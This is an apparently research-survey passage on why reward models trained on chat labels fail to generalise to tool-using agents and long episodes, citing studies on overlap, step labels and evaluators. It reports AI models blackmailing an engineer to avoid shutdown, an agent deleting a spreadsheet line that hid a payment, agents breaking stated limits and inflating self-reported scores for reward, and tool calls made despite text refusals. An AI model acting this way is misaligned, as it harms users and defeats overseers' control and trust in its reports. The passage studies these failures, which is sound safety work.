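Shortening the lag accounts for only part of that tenfold reduction in labels, because the method also chose more informative pairs. The thousandfold reduction at a million labels is extrapolated from fitted curves, since the experiments stopped at 200,000. The simulator that supplied the labels also judged the results, so the win rates can't show where its preferences differ from people's.

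*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) gives separate support for spreading checks over training. It penalised policies after random audits, holding the expected penalty constant, and found that frequent mild penalties improved response quality while rare severe ones hardly changed it. This suggests that a developer with a limited budget for trusted judgements would do better to use a few at a time throughout training than to save them for occasional large reviews.

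Online labelling thus needs fewer labels in total, but it needs them continuously. A simulated rater answers almost at once, while people take longer because they have to read the responses. If each batch of 64 labels took an hour to come back, 20,000 labels would take 13 days of uninterrupted work and 200,000 would take more than four months. The developer could keep training while waiting for each batch, but the labels would then again be for responses from an older version of the policy.

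## New tools and environments

Frequent labelling can keep up with a policy that changes gradually. It doesn't help when a developer first connects the policy to a file system or a web browser, because the reward model then has to score kinds of behaviour that no rater has judged. Developers call a language model that acts through such tools an agent, and they call the software that passes it information and carries out its commands a scaffold.

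Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that preference training on pairs of texts may not carry over to agents. Agents differ from chat models in what they read, what they can do, how long they interact with their surroundings and how they process information. For a reward model, it helps to separate new actions, new observations and new consequences.

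### One file deletion, three changes

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) describes a request from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. A user whose disk is almost full asks for help deleting files to free as much space as possible. A chat model can only give advice, such as emptying the downloads folder or checking the largest files first. Raters might have compared many such replies.

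An agent can also write a tool call, which names a function and its arguments, for instance a delete function and the path of the downloads folder. If no labelled prompt offered any tools, no rater could have seen this action in this setting, so the violation is structural. This holds even though a language model gives every string a positive probability, because the tool definitions are part of the prompt and the developer chose the prompts. Feature overlap could still make the existing labels useful, since deleting a folder and recommending its deletion share many features, such as which files would go and whether the user has agreed. If raters care only about such features, and the reward model recognises them in both formats, labels for the advice also apply to the call.

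The second change is in what the agent reads. Before deleting anything, it might list the folder's contents, and the listing becomes part of the text that the reward model scores. Users sometimes paste listings into chats, so the overlap violation may be only practical for this observation. Output from a tool that didn't exist during labelling could not have been labelled. Feature overlap can help here too, but the features are harder to recognise. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that short written scenarios usually state the facts that matter, while an agent often has to infer them from several sources. For example, a chat user might write that the folder holds their only wedding photos, but an agent might have to work this out from file names and the log of a failed backup.

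One relevant feature, whether an instruction comes from someone entitled to give it, may never have varied in the labelled data. In ordinary chats, instructions come from the user or the developer, but an agent may open a file or web page containing an instruction from a stranger, such as to delete the backups. If the labelled data contains only instructions from people entitled to give them, the labels can't show how raters would want the agent to treat other instructions. The violation is then structural even in the features, so feature overlap fails.

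The hardest change to detect is a change in the consequences of a response, because the text can stay the same. For example, a chat model writes a deletion command for the user to copy, while an agent writes the same command and its scaffold runs it. Every importance weight calculated from the text is 1, and the KL divergence is zero, but a rater who knew that the command would run might give a different label.

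Suppose the command is safe 95% of the time and gains the user 1 point, but destroys something irreplaceable the other 5% of the time and loses the user 50 points. Chat users catch nine in ten of these mistakes before running the command, so suggesting it is worth 0.95 − 0.005 × 50 = 0.70 points on average. A reply that asks which files matter is worth 0.50. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 55% of raters would prefer the command. If the scaffold runs the command at once, the command's value falls to 0.95 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55, and only 11% would prefer it. A reward model that had learned the chat preference perfectly would wrongly rank the command above the question.

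This violation is also structural, and feature overlap can't fix it if nothing was executed during labelling. The developer has to make the consequence vary in the data, for example by telling both the raters and the reward model whether a command will run. Even then, the problem can return because outside developers can place a model in scaffolds its maker has never seen, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note, and labels collected with one set of tools may not cover another.

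### The case of Claude 4

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested the Claude 4 models, and those of other companies, in fictional scenarios where an agent could misbehave to reach a goal or avoid replacement. Some models blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) later considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's alignment data consisted of ordinary chats without any tool use, although people also used the models as agents.

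Kutasov and colleagues first tried to fill the gap directly. They generated scenarios resembling the tests, collected Claude's responses, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI judge found no misbehaviour. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these reduced its average misalignment rate from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Selecting transcripts by the score of their preference model (Anthropic's name for the reward model it uses in RLHF) worked even less well. They believe that the preference model, like Claude, was "not well calibrated" about appropriate behaviour in this setting.

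The comparison between the two filters is the only result in Kutasov and colleagues' post that bears on the reward model. We would expect this result from a reward model with chat labels and few or no agent labels. But the evidence is indirect, since it comes from the behaviour of policies trained on the selected transcripts. They give no misalignment rate for the preference model's filter and don't compare its scores with human judgements of the same transcripts.

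Their other experiments concern only the policy, and some are evidence against the importance of overlap. The table gives the misalignment rate of Claude Sonnet 4 after training on different data. In the advice data, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model what to do.

| Training data | Size | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | – | 22% |
| Agent scenarios, filtered by an AI judge | 30M tokens | 15% |
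| Agent scenarios, with responses that discuss ethical reasons | about 30M tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85M tokens | about 1% |
| Chat advice about ethical dilemmas | 3M tokens | about 1% |

The advice data contained no tool calls, and the user, not the AI, had to decide what to do. Yet 3 million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. The data most like the tests helped little when the responses merely avoided misbehaving.

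Feature overlap may explain this. The advice conversations and the tests both involve a choice between following a rule and breaking it for a reasonable goal, which may matter more than whether the model acts or advises. The quality of the judgements also mattered. Claude reviewed each piece of advice against its constitution, a document describing the character and values Anthropic wants it to have, and rewrote the response to fit. When the researchers left out this rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely below the starting point. Good judgements about distant cases can therefore be more useful than poor judgements about the target cases.

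In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues changed the environments that Anthropic used for reinforcement learning on harmlessness. They added tool definitions, although the tools were never useful, and made the developer's instructions more varied and complex, but kept the users' requests the same. The model's behaviour on the agent tests then improved faster during training, by a small but significant amount. Mere exposure to the format of agent work may therefore help a policy apply what it learned in chat, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the instructions.

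These results show that a policy can generalise well across a structural violation of overlap, but they don't show whether a reward model can. The advice responses came from Claude's own revisions rather than a reward model's scores, and the post includes no test of whether a preference model trained on such chats would judge agents correctly. The researchers also had to run agent tests to learn that the advice data worked, so they still needed information about the target cases.

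Training close to the tests also made them less informative about agent behaviour that the extra data did not cover. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the artificial scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios.

### Reward models outside their training data

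*ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models more directly, using a benchmark of 1,500 requests, each with a list of available tools, a correct call and an incorrect one. The most common error in the incorrect calls was a wrong argument, such as a player count of 5 when the user had asked for 6. Eight reward models that do well on RewardBench, which consists mostly of ordinary text comparisons, were tested, and most did not generalise well to tool calls. Large language models prompted to pick the better call were all more than 80% accurate, so training on labelled tool calls is not the only way to get good judgements.

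Training reward models specifically for tool calls is efficient. Agarwal and colleagues trained reward models on 180,000 examples of correct and incorrect tool calls. The version with 1.5 billion parameters beat a general-purpose judge with 120 billion, and the versions with 7 and 14 billion beat every other model in the comparison. They also replaced function and argument names in the training data with random strings to keep models from repeating memorised answers. This probably helps with tools that appear later, because the reward model has to rely on a tool's description instead of a familiar name.

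The largest of these reward models also raised average accuracy on five other benchmarks from 39.5% to 64.4% when it picked the best of 32 attempts by a very small policy. It was less reliable on conversations with several turns, where it reduced the accuracy of one specialised 8-billion-parameter policy from 67.0% to 61.6%. *ToolRM* (2025), a different paper with the same short title, criticises Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark for covering only single turns and using wrong answers that strong reward models can easily reject. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), all three types of evaluator also struggled with whole records of tool use.

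People also want more from an agent than correct calls. A call that deletes exactly the folder the user named would count as correct even if the folder held their only copy of something. A reward model could therefore do well on these tests and still misjudge such a deletion.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) tests how well a model trained to predict an agent's success from the record of its work handles a new policy or a new environment. The measure is the chance that the model scores a successful attempt above a failed one, so 0.5 means guessing. On attempts by a policy missing from the training data, the average was 0.795 after training on one other policy and 0.835 after training on two, close to the average of about 0.86 for familiar policies. On a new benchmark, performance fell to or below that of an untrained version of the model, however many policies the training data included.

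Training on more policies helped the predictor generalize to another new policy but not to a new environment. When training covered all the benchmarks, a single model did as well as separate models for each domain, so adding labels from the new environment seems to fix the problem. The predictor learned to predict task success, and human preferences might behave differently, but the result suggests that transfer between policies is not good evidence of transfer between tools.

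The most encouraging evidence for transfer in reward models comes from Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*. Their reward model uses tools itself, searching Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature for evidence before choosing the better of two long answers. They trained it on about 27,000 pairs of answers. For each pair, the same language model answered a question with and without a relevant document, and the answer written with the document counted as better.

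The reward model was 91.3% accurate on new questions from the same three domains and averaged 78.5% on two benchmarks of ordinary comparisons from outside them. The next best model, trained on 420,000 examples, reached 78.1%. Hu and colleagues found that their training data overlapped very little with RewardBench, one of the two benchmarks, while the data of some competing models overlapped substantially. The result is therefore unlikely to come from memorised test cases.

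So a reward model can be useful well outside its training data, even with a modest number of labels. But the transfer here is from one kind of written answer to another. The reward model uses the tools, and the responses it judges take no actions. The results therefore don't show whether it would score a file deletion correctly.

The design could still help with new observations. A reward model with access to the file system could check whether a backup exists before scoring the deletion, instead of inferring this from the agent's account. Tool access made a large difference in these experiments. Another reward model, trained further on the same 27,000 pairs but without search, reached only 68.0% in the original domains. Looking up a fact doesn't show how much people care about it, though, so the reward model would still need labels to learn how to weigh losing a file against freeing space.

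### Refusals that do not carry over to tool calls

Safety training in chat often teaches a policy to refuse harmful requests in words. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same policies also refuse to make harmful tool calls. They wrote matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, some for chat and some for an agent with tools such as bank transfers and patient records. They used fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls, such as those that requested protected data or skipped an authorisation.

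The main measure is the share of harmful requests a model refused in chat for which the matched request with tools led to an unsafe call. Overall, this share ranged from 10% to 52% across five open models. The last two columns below show how it depended on the developer's instructions.

| Model | Harmful chat requests refused | Unsafe calls after a chat refusal, neutral instructions | The same, with safety reminders |
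|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 63% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 37% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 25% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 8% | 4% |

The agent requests named particular tools and the chat requests didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having tools. A low rate of tool calls can also be misleading. Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

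Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity associated with refusal. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available, and weaker activity predicted unsafe calls in all five. Feature overlap is useful only if a model detects the same feature in both settings, and these models seem to have detected harmful requests less reliably when they had tools. This is only part of the explanation, though. Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping tool use altogether.

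An earlier study, *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), found an even more direct mismatch. All six models tested sometimes refused a request in their text while carrying it out in the accompanying tool call. This happened 219 times even when the developer's instructions stressed safety.

Text training sometimes transfers to tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) fine-tuned several small models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. Three of the models then made fewer harmful tool calls and still handled the ordinary requests tested. The same training damaged tool use in others. Llama 3.2 3B made tool calls for only 80.7% of benign requests, and two other models stopped making them for these requests. The experiment used one training run per model, so it doesn't establish how common either outcome is.

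All these studies measure policies. A policy could behave badly despite being trained with a good reward model, or behave well despite a bad one. Unsafe tool calls therefore show that chat training didn't reliably produce safe agents, but not how a reward model would have scored the calls.

### Unseen tasks and later training

Labelling agent behaviour closes the gap between chat training data and tool use, but developers can't label every task. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safe behaviour is inherently harder to extend to new tasks than competent behaviour. An agent can free disk space by running nearly the same command on any folder, but to do so safely it has to know what the folder contains, who uses it and whether copies exist. A small change in the task can therefore call for a very different action.

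In one experiment, a small language model learned to update customer records by imitating GPT-5.2. One version of GPT-5.2, the "safe teacher", received safety requirements, such as notifying users before saving personal information. The other, the "unsafe teacher", did not. On familiar tasks, the small model imitated both about equally well, with errors of 16.5 for the safe teacher and 15.8 for the unsafe one. On unseen tasks, the error rose to 25.9 for the safe teacher but only to 16.9 for the unsafe one.

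Slutzky and colleagues also prove a related result for a simple control problem with disturbances. Under certain conditions, the best controller changes much faster from task to task when it has to be robust. In simulations, a large gap remained on unseen tasks even with unlimited data from the training tasks, as it would under a structural violation. The language-model experiment measures distance from the teacher, not harm, and its learner had only 1 billion parameters. A larger model might imitate the safe teacher better.

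*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) reports much better transfer. Its defence against harmful plans spread over several turns was set up using 55 tasks in a file system, then tested in eight other environments, including databases, shopping sites and a code repository. Across three model families, the overall attack success rate in the new environments ranged from 0% to 6.8%, and it never exceeded 13.3% in any one environment. The two studies may disagree because recognising a harmful plan is similar in a file system and a database, while the safe way to update a customer record depends more on the task. However, they also used different models and methods.

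Plaut tests whether agent safety survives later training for helpfulness. He ran 19 open-weight models on ToolEmu, and all of them scored poorly on safety, typically acting at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. He then took four of these models, which had scored poorly despite safety training from their developers, and trained them on comparisons between agent records, using a method that needs no reward model. AI judges scored the results on tasks held out from training.

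His measure of persistence compares three policies:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S(\text{safety, then helpfulness}) - S(\text{helpfulness only})}{S(\text{safety only}) - S(\text{helpfulness only})}$$

Here $S$ is the safety score after the training named in brackets. The average value was 0.84, where 0 means helpfulness training erased the earlier gain and 1 means it left the gain intact. Plaut used one benchmark and fairly small models, and he could not rule out that his helpfulness training was ineffective. Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that improvements from training on documents about Claude's constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

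The effects of safety training on agent tasks can therefore survive further training, but the policy may still meet situations that the safety training didn't anticipate. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports new failures in simulations with frontier models, despite progress on the original blackmail tests. In one, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company. He asked it to remove a spreadsheet line that he called outdated. The line recorded a $35,000 payment from the company to him, and an investor had just asked why the total seemed low.

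GPT-5.5 removed the line, although it later refused to alter board minutes to show that the payment had been approved. The request to delete an outdated line looks harmless without the files and emails the agent had read, which made it look like an attempt to conceal evidence. Lynch and colleagues searched for such failures, so their examples don't show how often agents behave this way in real use. They do show that refusing an openly harmful request and noticing harm in a collection of documents are different skills.

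### Rewards that a program can check

Much of the training that makes agents capable doesn't use a reward model. Instead, a program checks whether the code passes its tests or the agent completed the task, and the result becomes the reward. The program can score any output from any policy because it wasn't learned from a distribution of labelled examples, so one could argue that the overlap problem disappears for agents.

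A program that measures an outcome can still do so when the agent uses a new tool. For example, it can count the bytes of disk space freed by any tool, old or new. But if the user also wants to keep certain files, the program won't account for this unless a developer has written a check for it. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) studies what happens when agents receive such limits in their instructions but the reward leaves them out.

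Shen built tasks in which an agent could obey the limits and still finish, but could earn more by breaking them. Let $T$ be all possible trajectories, $C$ those that respect the limits, and $V(\tau)$ the task reward for trajectory $\tau$. Each task satisfies

$$\max_{\tau \in C} V(\tau) < \max_{\tau \in T \setminus C} V(\tau)$$

In one task, an agent uses an external service to complete computing jobs, and its instructions limit how often it may call the service. Calls beyond the limit produce more genuine work, so the program's measurement is accurate. Shen trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the task reward alone, and another with a penalty for any violation. The table gives the results when the limit applied.

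| | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of real work | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Attempts that broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Attempts completed without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |

A developer who looked only at the work would see a clear improvement from the task reward, but would miss that the model had also learned to ignore a limit stated in its instructions. In another task, where the program read the agent's own report on a software repair, the reported score approached its maximum while the actual repairs got worse.

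Shen mixed tasks that had this temptation with others in which the agent had permission to use the extra resources. Having fewer tasks with the conflict slowed the agent in learning to break the limit but didn't prevent it. When a quarter of the training tasks had the conflict, the agent broke the limit profitably in 18.8% of test attempts, compared with 81.3% after the same amount of training when all of them did. With continued training, the figure for the one-quarter mixture rose to 97.9%.

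The penalty removes the incentive if it exceeds the most that an agent can gain by breaking the limit:

$$\lambda > \max_{\tau \in T \setminus C} V(\tau) - \max_{\tau \in C} V(\tau)$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. Training with it also transferred to new workflows. On 32 unseen tasks in which the required evidence changed along the way, the share of attempts completed without a violation was 89.1% with the penalty and 53.1% without it. Both policies did all the required work. This is more evidence that policies can learn safe behaviour that extends beyond the training tasks.

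These small, artificial tasks are designed to reward violations, so they don't show how often ordinary training contains such conflicts. They also involve no reward model. They do show that measuring the work accurately is not enough when the reward omits a limit that people care about.

The penalty worked because Shen could write each limit as a program that checked the agent's history. A developer could do the same for some deletions, for example by forbidding changes outside one folder. But no general program recognises which files a user would miss. Developers have to get that judgement from people, or from a model that predicts what people would say, which needs labels from relevant cases. Program-checked training may make those labels more urgent. Kutasov and colleagues warn that the range of environments used for such training is growing rapidly, and that developers can no longer assume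 standard alignment data will generalise as well as it did.

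## Episodes longer than those that were labelled

Even labels from the right environment, with the right tools, may not cover an agent's work if the labelled episodes were short. A record of 48,000 tokens is roughly 36,000 words and takes about two and a half hours to read, and a rater has to read two for each comparison. Developers therefore have good reason to label short episodes, but the reward model also has to score long ones.

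### Small differences multiply

An agent's trajectory alternates between actions, which the policy chooses, and observations, which the environment returns. If the labelled and the new episodes take place in the same environment, the probabilities of the observations cancel out of the importance weight. For a trajectory $\tau$ with horizon $H$ (the number of steps), only the policy's choices remain:

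$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{old}}(\tau)} = \prod_{k=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_k \mid h_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k \mid h_k)}$$

Here $h_k$ is the record before action $a_k$. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the KL divergence between whole trajectories is the sum of the average divergences at each step.

Suppose a coding agent used to read the error log before half of its edits and now reads it before 66% of them. If each edit counts as a step, the divergence is about 0.05 nats per step. Over 20 steps it adds up to 1 nat, so by Chatterjee and Diaconis's exponential rule, reweighting would need about 3 labelled episodes. Over 500 steps it adds up to 25 nats, and reweighting would need about 70 billion. The true number could be a thousand times higher or lower, but even 70 million long episodes are far more than people could label. A real agent would probably diverge faster,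 because a single step may contain hundreds of tokens.

Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, prove that the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the horizon $H$. If the reward at each step is weighted by the product of the ratios up to that step, the estimate's mean squared error can grow at least as fast as $2^H$. Dividing by the total weight, a common way to make such estimates more stable, can still require on the order of $2^H$ trajectories to shrink the error by a constant factor. For example, suppose the old policy chose at random between two actions at every step, while the new policy always takes the first. Only one labelled episode in $2^H$ then matches the new policy, or about one in a million for 20 steps.

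These are worst cases, and Guo and colleagues also describe cases where the effective horizon is much shorter. Steps at which both policies act alike have a ratio of 1, so they do not change the product. If an update changes only a three-step routine that the agent uses once per episode, the effective horizon is 3, however long the episode is. But reinforcement learning on whole episodes usually changes behaviour more widely.

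An episode can also pass through a point where the distribution of states is the same under both policies. The parts before and after that point can then have separate weights, so the ratios don't multiply across the whole episode. A coding agent might come close to this if it finished each stage of a job by saving the project in a standard form and starting a new conversation.

### Comparing states instead of whole episodes

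Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, call this exponential growth the curse of horizon and offer a way around it. They assume a Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. Instead of comparing how likely each policy is to produce a whole trajectory, they compare how often each policy visits each state. If $d_{\text{old}}(s)$ and $d_{\text{new}}(s)$ are these frequencies, the new policy's average reward per step is

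$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a \,\sim\, \text{old}}\left[\frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\; r(s,a)\right]$$

The weight now has two factors, whatever the length of the episode.

In their example, the states form a ring. Suppose the old policy moves clockwise 70% of the time, and the new one moves anticlockwise 70% of the time. Over 100 steps, the trajectory distributions diverge by 34 nats, so weighting whole trajectories would take about 500 trillion of them. But both policies visit every point on the ring equally often, so the first factor is always 1 and no weight is larger than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

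*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) analyses when this helps. Under mild conditions, the variance of trajectory weighting grows exponentially with length in long episodes, while the weight of almost every episode shrinks towards zero. In the error-log example, a typical labelled episode of 500 steps would have a weight of about 2 trillionths. With state weights, the variance grows only with the square of the length, if both factors have an upper limit. The total reward also grows with length, so the relative error need not grow. State weights can be worse for short episodes. In one two-step example, exact state weights had a variance of 0.32, compared with 0.23 for trajectory weights.

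The same analysis shows why the method may do little for a language model agent. The weight of a state and action is the average of the trajectory weights over all the histories that lead there. On the ring, many histories lead to the same point, and averaging over them evens out the extremes. But a language model chooses its next action by reading the whole transcript, so the state has to include the transcript. Only one history leads to each such state, which leaves nothing to average, and the state weight is the full product again.

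A coarser description of the state could restore the benefit. If a rater's judgement of a step depends only on the user's request, the files in the folder and the latest test results, developers can average over all histories that share those features. This is feature overlap applied to states. Unlike hospitals evaluating a risky treatment, developers can also run the new policy in a test environment and count how often it reaches each kind of state. But Liu, Tang and colleagues also assume that the old policy visits every state, and counting the new policy's visits can't supply labels for states the old policy never reached.

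By step 400, an agent may be relying on notes it wrote at step 50, editing files it created, and working around a bug it introduced and has since forgotten. If the developer stopped every labelled episode after 20 steps, no rater could have judged a step in these circumstances. This is a structural violation of overlap unless the features that matter also occur early in an episode. Fixing a typo is probably much the same at step 400 as at step 10, but deciding whether to trust a note written 350 steps earlier has no early equivalent.

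Labelled episodes in published datasets tend to be short. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 8,509 human step labels on 1,000 episodes, an average of 8.5 steps per episode, and about 11% of the episodes had 16 steps or more. Plan-RewardBench, the benchmark of tool-use records introduced in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, averages 10.6 turns per record, with a maximum of 64. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) allow their search agents up to 60 tool calls in training and 80 in testing, and describe agent episodes that run to hundreds of calls. The first two datasets are for testing evaluators, and companies may have labels for longer episodes. The limits of 60 and 80 calls are maximums rather than typical lengths.

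### Adding up scores for short pieces

A common way to avoid labelling long episodes is to label short pieces and add up their scores. Christiano and colleagues popularised this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which people compared short video clips of simulated robots and game-playing agents. It relies on additivity, the assumption that the value of an episode is the sum of the rewards for its steps:

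$$R(\tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{H} r(s_k, a_k)$$

If additivity holds, the reward model never has to judge a whole episode. It needs overlap only for single steps in their states.

Suppose a user keeps a photo archive on a laptop and a copy on an external drive, and asks an agent to free some space. Deleting either copy alone is worth 1 point, but deleting both is worth -50. If the agent deletes both and each rater sees a clip of only one deletion, each will give it +1, so the episode that destroyed the photos totals +2. No fixed pair of scores for the two deletions could give the right total whether the agent deletes the laptop copy, the drive copy or both.

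The scores are additive again if the state records whether another copy exists, since the second deletion can then score −51. Any judgement of an episode can be written as a sum if the state includes the whole history, because the last step can be assigned the entire score. But the rater then has to know the history, and late states are again unlike anything in the labelled data. Short clips make overlap easier to achieve because they leave out earlier context, but additivity may require that context.

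Labels comparing clips of equal length also can't determine whether an agent should finish quickly or keep going. Comparisons determine only differences between scores, so adding 0.1 to the reward for every step changes both clips' totals by the same amount and fits the labels equally well. But the same change adds 50 points to a 500-step episode and only 10 to a 100-step one. The reward model will still score longer or shorter episodes higher, so the policy may learn to pad its episodes or stop early. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists a similar length preference among the biases of AI judges, and its benchmark measures how often a judge chooses a record with padded steps.

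An experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that simple addition does favour length too much. Agents made eight attempts at each question in GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks. A judge model labelled every step as correct, neutral or harmful, and the researchers used these labels to choose one attempt per question. The table shows how often the chosen attempt was right.

| Judge | Most correct steps | Highest share of correct steps | Predicted outcome only | Outcome, then steps |
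|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 41.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 45.3% | 49.1% | 35.9% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.7% | 45.3% | 47.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 50.9% | 54.7% | 56.6% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.1% | 54.7% | 56.6% | 58.5% |

The share of correct steps was a better guide than their number for all five judges. Step labels still helped, since combining them with a prediction of the outcome always beat the prediction alone. The percentages are consistent with a test of 53 questions, so a gap of 3.8 points would be only two questions.

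The human labels also show that a failed episode can consist mostly of correct steps. On BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls, failed episodes averaged 9.6 steps, of which 64.3% were correct and 31.9% harmful. Scoring each correct step +1 and each harmful step −1 would give the average failed episode a total of about +3.

Fan and colleagues had their annotators label a mistake as harmful, along with every later step that depended on it, until the agent corrected the mistake. When the judges instead labelled each step independently, accuracy with the combined method fell from 64.2% to 50.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking and from 58.5% to 52.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking. The better judges therefore seem to benefit from treating a step as part of a longer chain.

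### Labelling whole episodes

A developer can instead ask raters for one judgement of each episode and let the reward model work out which steps deserve the credit. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that this also depends on additivity. Let $C$ be the largest importance weight of any state and action at any step under the best policy. If rewards add up and the reward model can represent them, the number of labelled episodes needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's total reward is roughly

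$$n \approx \frac{H^4\, C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

This ignores constants and logarithmic factors. They also prove that the dependence on $H$ is unavoidable with one score per episode. Making episodes ten times longer requires 10,000 times as many labels for the same absolute error, or 100 times as many for the same error relative to the largest possible total. The number of labels grows quickly with episode length, but far more slowly than exponentially, and overlap is required only in single steps.

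Comparisons between episodes give the same dependence on $H$, apart from constants that depend on how raters choose and can matter in long episodes. If two episodes differ by 10 points, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 99.995% of raters will prefer the better one, so their choices carry almost no information about the size of the gap.

However, Ren and Xie prove that learning can take on the order of $2^H$ episodes when an episode succeeds only if every step does, even if $C$ is small and the environment is fully predictable. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two actions, only one of them right, and the labelled agents chose at random. Every correct action appears in about half of the episodes, so each step has overlap on its own. But only about one episode in a million succeeds, and the rest all receive the same label, whether the agent made one mistake or twenty. Much agent work is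 partly like this. For example, a database migration fails if the agent gets 19 steps right and then overwrites the only backup.

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) allows the reward to depend on the whole trajectory in any way. Its guarantee then requires the labelled trajectories to cover those of the target policy, and its lower bounds support the need for a condition of this kind. The condition can be weaker than a limit on trajectory weights, because it depends only on differences that would affect the output of some candidate reward function. A developer who knew that raters cared about only a few features of an episode could therefore use much less data. Without such knowledge, a developer who stops assuming that the reward is a sum over steps again needs overlap in whole trajectories.

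### How well evaluators judge long episodes

Reward models might generalise from short episodes to long ones anyway. Plan-RewardBench tests how well evaluators judge whole tool-use trajectories. It contains 1,171 pairs, each showing two attempts at the same task with the same tools. The tasks involve planning, recovering from errors, refusing unsafe requests, and recognising when no tool is suitable. About 70% of the trajectories are natural attempts by agents, and the rest contain deliberate faults, such as a forgotten budget limit or an invented tool result.

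A panel of AI judges produced the preference labels. Two people also judged 291 of the pairs and largely agreed with each other. Their kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 across task types.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* compares six reward models that give each trajectory a score, three that write a critique before choosing, and twelve general language models acting as judges. The best judge, Qwen-Plus, was 70.0% accurate on average, and the best of the six models that give scores, which has 70 billion parameters, reached 69.2%. GPT-5 was the most accurate on unsafe requests, at 84.8%, but got 45.8% right on the hardest planning tasks with several user turns. Accuracy varied with the number of turns as follows.

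| Turns | Language model judges | Scoring reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

Scoring reward models performed close to chance on the longest episodes. But accuracy didn't fall steadily with length, and both groups did best at 16 to 20 turns. The mix of tasks probably explains part of this, since tasks where no tool is suitable average only 2.2 turns and are difficult for other reasons.

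The paper also reports that performance drops sharply when the input exceeds 32,000 tokens, with several evaluators doing worse than chance. The longest single trajectory has fewer than 30,000 tokens, so this result must come from judges that read both trajectories at once. The drop may reflect the difficulty of reading a very long input more than the difficulty of judging a long episode.

Some of the errors do depend on how late steps relate to early ones. Judges often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of an episode if many harmless turns came before it. When a user changed a request partway through, weaker judges still rewarded agents for completing the original plan. Adding up scores for short clips would produce similar errors, because high scores for the early turns would outweigh the low score for the final violation, and a clip of an agent following the old plan would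 look like good work.

Imperfect evaluators can still be useful. In a separate test on BFCL, an agent made four attempts at each task and an evaluator picked one. Random picks scored 49.3% overall, and a perfect evaluator's picks would have scored 61.5%. Qwen-Plus's picks scored 55.1%, about half of the possible gain, and those of Skywork-Reward-V2, a scoring reward model, scored 52.1%, about a quarter. However, choosing among four attempts does little to exploit an evaluator's mistakes, and reinforcement learning would exploit them much more.

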